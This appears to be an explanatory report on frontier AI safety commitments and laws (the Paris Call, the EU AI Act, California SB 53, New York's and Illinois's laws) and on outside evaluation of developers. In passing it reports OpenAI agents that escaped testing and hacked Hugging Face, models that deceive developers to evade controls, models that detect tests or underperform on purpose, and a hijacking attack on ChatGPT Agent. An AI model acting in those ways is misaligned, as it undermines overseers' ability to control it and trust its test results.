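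The old escape clause also returns. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing practice is to admit no evaluators could argue that it has kept this promise.

Governments recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not commit to passing any.

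#### Commitments on incident alerts

Both governments and companies committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network in one country, for example, a warning system would let other governments and developers look for the same behaviour in their own systems before it spread.

For incident reporting to work, everyone has to agree on what counts as a serious incident, whom to tell and how quickly. The signatories recognised "the value of" agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about them, and saw value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. None of this obliges anyone to report an incident. Governments made the firmest promise in this part, committing to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. In a year, anyone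 can check whether each government has opened one.

#### What is still missing

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. The text contains no thresholds, although in 2024 ministers had set themselves the task of proposing some. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had no objection to the statement's contents, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

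Mistral's record supports him. By June 2026 it still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The Paris Call lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, but its signatories did not ask who had kept them.

The participants may also disagree about how far checking should go. In the version on the French president's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", and the Dutch version matches. The Canadian version leaves out verification. This may be a drafting slip, since the Canadian text keeps the passage on independent evaluation. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If they do, a company might meet the standard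 in one signatory country and fail it in another.

The strongest argument for the Paris Call is that companies and governments signed the same text. It also makes several promises definite enough to check: the repository, the common format for results, the shutdown systems and the whistleblower channels. The Seoul commitments had only one such promise, the deadline for publishing a framework.

### What governments plan for 2027

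On 23 November, two weeks after the meeting in Paris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had welcomed the Call for Control in September, and he now set a deadline for a similar idea.

The Secretary-General cannot require any state to negotiate. A year would be very short for a treaty, since even the EU needed four years for its AI Act. It would be long enough to agree on a declaration or to start formal negotiations with a mandate. None of the summits has started such negotiations.

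The next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, comes five months before Guterres's deadline. By then, the signatories of the Paris Call will have had seven months to set up their repository and reporting channels.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in the same year. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI "at the heart" of it, according to a British and Canadian government statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The two governments also agreed to work on common security standards and explore coordinated model evaluations. The G20 includes the United States and China, which have stayed out of the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

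## Which promises have become law?

Companies that signed the Paris Call promised to comply with safety standards set by national authorities, but few authorities have set any. The main exceptions are the European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois. All four have turned one Seoul promise into law by requiring companies to write a safety framework and follow it, although the Illinois requirement starts only in 2028. None of the three states requires a company to halt a model whose risks it cannot control, which was the most dramatic promise made at Seoul. The European Union comes closer, through a voluntary code whose signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

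### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Parliament passed the AI Act two months before the Seoul summit, so the Act did not come from the promises companies made there. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, argues that the European, American and Seoul texts developed side by side, with many of the same companies, academics and campaigners working on them.

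The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The lower level starts at about 10^23 training operations and covers technical documentation and copyright. The upper level covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, can also move a smaller model to the upper level.

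A separate Code of Practice, not the Act itself, explains how to carry out the four upper duties. Companies that sign it commit to a safety framework much like the one promised at Seoul. They must also have outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

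Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they are meeting their legal duties, while other companies have to show this in their own way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

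The Code's publication rule is weaker than the Seoul text's. A signatory must give its framework to the AI Office but only has to publish a summary, and only where this helps to limit risk. Mistral could therefore comply with the Code and still break its Seoul promise to publish.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require a company to correct a fault. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Act also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that none of the three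 American states has.

Legislators have already amended the EU AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes a package that, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems for generating sexual images of people without their consent.

### California's SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter than the law it eventually passed. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. He objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

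Newsom signed its successor, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators had softened the bill before he signed it. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee records that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. According to CSIS, they also added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and later removed it.

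The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control.

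A large developer has to:

- publish a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and the company's own internal use of its models
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
- publish a report when it releases a model, or before, that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved
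- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities.

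SB 53 goes further than the Seoul commitments in two ways. It specifically covers internal use, which the commitments did not, and it requires the report published at release to describe the involvement of outside evaluators, for which the commitments set no date. That timing was central to the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose outside testers Google named five months after release. The label "experimental" would not have helped Google much under SB 53, since the law treats a model as deployed once third parties can use it. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and Google might have claimed that it was only collecting feedback, but that would have been hard to maintain for a model open to all its free users.

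SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a larger problem. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models had passed it: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the European and Californian thresholds. Companies seldom publish the real numbers, so the public cannot be sure whom the law covers. But xAI and OpenAI already had frameworks, and by these estimates none of the eight Seoul signatories that had failed to publish one has a model above the threshold. SB 53 therefore seems mostly to bind companies that had already kept the promise on paper.

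Newsom's objection to the vetoed bill also applies to SB 53, which covers only models that are expensive to train, from companies with high revenue. The law partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two have followed it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments,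 which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the original with California's model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions and its ten topics. It differs in these ways:

- Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, not 15 days.
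- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- An office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme, can write further rules on reporting, and charges the companies for its costs.
- There is no protection for whistleblowers.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so this requirement is weaker than a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

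Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law has New York's reporting deadline and penalties, and whistleblower protections like California's. Its main addition is a requirement that every large developer hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. The auditor and developer may have no financial ties apart from the fee, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

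### One promise in four laws

The table follows the promise to write a safety framework and keep to it.

| Law | Who needs a framework | What it must contain | Who judges | Maximum penalty | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Signatories whose model poses systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | The measures listed in the Code | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
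| California SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | How the company "approaches" ten topics | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | "In detail", how the company "handles" ten topics | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
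| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in California | How the company "approaches" ten topics | An auditor every year, and a court if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2028 |

### Liability for breaking your own rules

The three state laws hold a company to whatever thresholds and safeguards it has written, but do not tell it what those should be. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

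Suppose a company's framework states that an outside laboratory will test each new model for help with biological weapons at least 30 days before release. The company falls behind a competitor and releases its next model ten days after the test. An employee reports this to the attorney general, who sues. The court has to compare the test date with the release date. Nobody needs to prove that the model is dangerous or has hurt anyone, and the company cannot reply that its promise was voluntary. This is an improvement on Seoul, where nobody had the job of judging compliance.

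Now suppose the competitor's framework says it will "consider outside testing where appropriate". The competitor released its model with no outside testing, but it has not violated its framework. Only the company that promised more faces a penalty, of up to $1 million, so any competent lawyer would advise taking the dates and numbers out of a framework.

Companies seem to see it this way. Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document for California, which Gallagher criticised, and this leaves its detailed policy outside the law. In February 2026, OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and it would probably argue the same in court.

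The laws contain some protection against empty frameworks. Every framework has to cover the ten topics, and a company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. New York's wording is the strictest, because a company that wrote only that it would act "as appropriate" would struggle to argue that it had described its methods "in detail". But no state sets a minimum safety standard, so a company could comply by writing, in great detail, that it would tolerate very high risks.

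Companies can also change their frameworks easily. California's SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. A company could in principle rewrite an inconvenient rule, release the model the next day and publish the new rule three weeks later. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which the law would have allowed as long as the company explained why.

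Even a clear breach may not cost much. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the California law covers, and delaying a leading model by a few weeks would probably cost far more. The total penalty could be higher if a court counted each day or each release as a separate violation, but the statute doesn't specify how to count them. The European maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which is at least fifteen times as much for these companies.

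### Enforcement so far

No enforcement step so far has led to a fine under these laws. Most of the steps concern the AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. These requests come before any formal proceedings, but a company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers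 are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. Under the summit pledges, by contrast, each company decided for itself how much to reveal, and its decision was final.

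The case may depend on whether the Act applies to tests. Lawyers quoted in the press say its research exemption covers models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. That broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep a dangerous model in testing for months without any obligations to the EU, even though much of the risk arises inside companies.

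California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its findings, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state sued on 16 November, and Bonta accused the company of using a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" to test models that it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

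The reported grounds for the lawsuit are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, both much older than SB 53. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may help explain why the state turned to them. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could argue that OpenAI's agents did that, but OpenAI could dispute every part of the claim. Under the EU's Code, the same attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

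The clearest accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul promises. In September 2026 it said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The alleged breach is the kind the law was written for, because it is easy to check whether an assessment has been published. But only the attorney general can sue, so the group can only draw attention to it.

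Nobody outside California's state government can tell how many incidents companies have reported there. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's is due in 2029.

Florida has no frontier law, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. His request comes closer to the Seoul promise to halt than anything in the three states' frontier laws.

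### State laws or one federal rule

The three states deliberately copied one another on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the outcome as a "de facto national compliance standard". Opponents of state laws argue that a company should not have to follow several sets of rules for one model. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden call the result an "emerging patchwork". The objection has more force in other areas of AI law, where states have introduced hundreds of bills on different subjects.

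Compliance costs also look modest so far. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers that compliance work done for California and New York should need only small adjustments for Illinois until the audits start. After that, companies may have trouble finding auditors, because few firms have AI safety knowledge, auditing experience and financial independence. These are lawyers' forecasts for clients, and nobody has yet measured the actual costs.

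The pace of technical change is a better argument against detailed statutes. A threshold of 10^26 operations could become useless within a few years if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The AI Office can respond by designating a particular model, while an American state would normally have to amend its law. This is a reason to let a regulator update the rules, as New York has partly done, but it is a weak argument against requiring developers to follow a published framework, because that duty does not depend on any particular technology.

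According to CSIS, the strictest state proposals failed, and the ones that passed resembled what leading companies were already doing. That resemblance made it possible to pass a law at all, though critics can fairly say that the companies have agreed to be bound by their existing practices. But a company that wants to abandon those practices now has to do so publicly and give reasons.

President Trump's administration wants a single federal rule with light requirements. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state laws, but by the end of June Congress had not passed a replacement. Bonta has opposed each federal attempt to block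 state regulation. In September 2026 he and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress itself to regulate the large developers.

A federal rule would not have to abolish the state ones. California and New York can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole law if the standard includes independent audits.

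So far the US government has mostly relied on cooperation. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls therefore give it at least one way to restrict a model without the company's consent, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners, not to make it safe.

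### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

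One argument for involving a court is that, without one, an official could stop a product on weak evidence or to punish a company that had fallen out of favour. The draft would also have created a power to block models, which none of the three state laws does.

The problem with Anthropic's draft is its standard of proof. Suppose tests cannot rule out that a new model gives novices serious help in making a pathogen, a result several developers have reported. A rule requiring the developer to prove safety would delay the release, but Anthropic's draft would allow it, because doubt about a model is not proof of imminent catastrophe. The government would also need to build its case from evidence held mostly by the company. And because the harm might come months after release, when somebody uses the model to plan an attack, a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent on the day of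 the hearing.

Overriding state laws could weaken oversight. If the final version removed the audits that Illinois requires and left evaluators unlicensed, it would replace an existing legal check on companies with a blocking power that the government could seldom use.

### What China requires

China's binding rules are older than any of these laws. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023, before the Bletchley summit. They require providers of influential public AI services to complete a security assessment and registration before release. Officials can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the fault, and can suspend its service.

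On the four-part test, this is stronger than the American laws in some respects, because the state judges the company before release and can stop the service. But the assessment deals mainly with unlawful content, such as material that threatens state security or social order. The Measures do not require a developer to set thresholds for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, or to publish a safety framework. They also do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. They would therefore not cover an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents during internal testing, although China's general laws against hacking would still apply.

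## How could outsiders check that a company keeps its word?

California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own safety framework, but somebody has to discover the breach first. Outsiders can read what the company publishes, test its models, audit its records, place evaluators in its offices, collect reports of accidents and listen to its staff. With nearly all of these methods, the company still decides part of what outsiders see.

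### Reading what companies publish

Outsiders can read a company's published documents without its permission. By doing so, they found that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no safety framework and that an xAI model had exceeded xAI's own limit on dishonesty.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests checking companies' promises more systematically. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, runs a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Analysts confirm or discard each item, then compare the results with what governments declare and what inspectors find. A research group could build a similar database for AI without the consent of any company or government. However, it would have no inspectors' findings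 to compare with the companies' own statements, and the nuclear system depends on that comparison.

In a November 2026 review of Anthropic, METR interviewed staff, studied internal data that the company had supplied over about 11 weeks, and compared the public and private versions of its August risk report. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic publishes more about its safety work than most of its rivals, but even a careful reader of the public report could not have discovered the understatement.

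### Testing by safety institutes

Tests can show what a model can do and how easily people can get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government reports that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, although they got past some of the protections on every system. A company's own statement that its safeguards had improved would be much weaker evidence.

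Outside testers' results depend on what the company gives them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the American testing centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The testers found two flaws and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. But when the testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

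For tests of biological misuse, OpenAI gave the British institute its internal policies and versions of its models with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A tester who has only the public product can learn whether the model refuses a dangerous request, but not how much the model could help someone who got past the refusal.

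Outside testers' access to models is voluntary, and it can come late, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why even timely tests of a finished model have limits. A model used inside the company can do serious damage long before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. The risk also depends on procedures that a test of the model alone does not cover, such as whether the company monitors every place where its staff use it.

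Some models also now suspect when they are being tested (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how such a model will act when it thinks nobody is watching. Tests of dangerous abilities are more reliable, but only when the model succeeds, because a model that fails might have held back on purpose.

### Auditing whether a company followed its framework

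An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, ran them on time, and let the right people make the decision. That requires internal records and conversations with staff. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a later review, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal assessment and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

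Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific claims a developer has made about safety. Suppose a company states that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal systems. An auditor could compare the agents that ran last month with those the monitoring software recorded, and a single agent missing from the software's records would prove the statement false. An auditor could not test a vague statement, such as that the company "takes monitoring seriously", in this way.

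The vague wording that weakened the Seoul commitments also weakens audits, including those that Illinois will require annually from 2028.

An auditor also sees mainly what the company chooses to provide. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, so a company that disliked a finding could withhold the non-public facts that supported it. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company has released anything, which helps cover internal use.

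### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can notice things that nobody thought to show an auditor. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects them to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing models, and speak directly to employees. It lists checking that a company is keeping its safety commitments as one of their tasks.

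In an early trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how the company monitored its AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could not say what OpenAI had removed from the summary, and they had not verified that it had fixed the flaws they found.

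In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies worried that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival.

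#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

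Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which allows the most freedom. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

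#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
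- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask for publication delays, but its agreement with Apollo does not let it demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can also describe the restrictions on their work, a right that Apollo describes as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

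The assessors have much less access than Altman had promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

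Zvi also notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters more here than the lack of access to messages. The organisations are doing valuable work by studying the behaviour of OpenAI's models and the quality of its tests, but if the company skipped a step that its framework requires, none of them would be responsible for finding out.

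#### Who controls the arrangement

The published terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI are detailed enough to compare directly.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
| Who pays | Donors; METR accepts no fee | Transluce accepts no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
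| Who decides what it sees | Anthropic, which has named three excluded categories | OpenAI, which grants or refuses each further request |
| Who can publish | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce; OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about models used only internally |
| Who can end the access | Anthropic | OpenAI; the pilot lasts six weeks unless the two agree on more |

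METR has better terms than Transluce, especially on publication. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious restriction because outsiders cannot test those models independently. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. Transluce will also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

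In both cases the company chose its evaluator and could dismiss it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, also objected to the small number of evaluators. He said that large banks have whole teams of examiners, and that six people reading everything a frontier company produces would spend most of their time just keeping up.

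The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a company pays its own evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to supply embedded evaluators, and that the company admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Refusing a fee removes this conflict, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access and might not be invited back after a harsh report. Independent funding would not solve that problem unless somebody other than the company could also appoint the evaluator.

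METR's November findings suggest that the problem is manageable, at least for now. METR contradicted Anthropic's public account shortly before the company's planned initial public offering. But Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from giving more detailed estimates. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

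### Incident reports

Incidents show how a model and its safeguards behave in situations that testers did not plan. European and Californian rules already require companies to report them, so a regulator can learn about them without entering the company. But the company has to notice the incident, decide that it meets the legal definition and describe it accurately. In its suit against OpenAI, California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Nobody outside the company can judge that number without seeing what OpenAI recorded and how it classified each event.

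A report is most useful when outsiders can investigate it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There were so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident. Investigators of a large incident may therefore have to rely on the kind of system they are investigating.

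### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may know things that don't appear in any report, such as which test a manager cancelled. They need a safe way to tell outsiders, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they have one.

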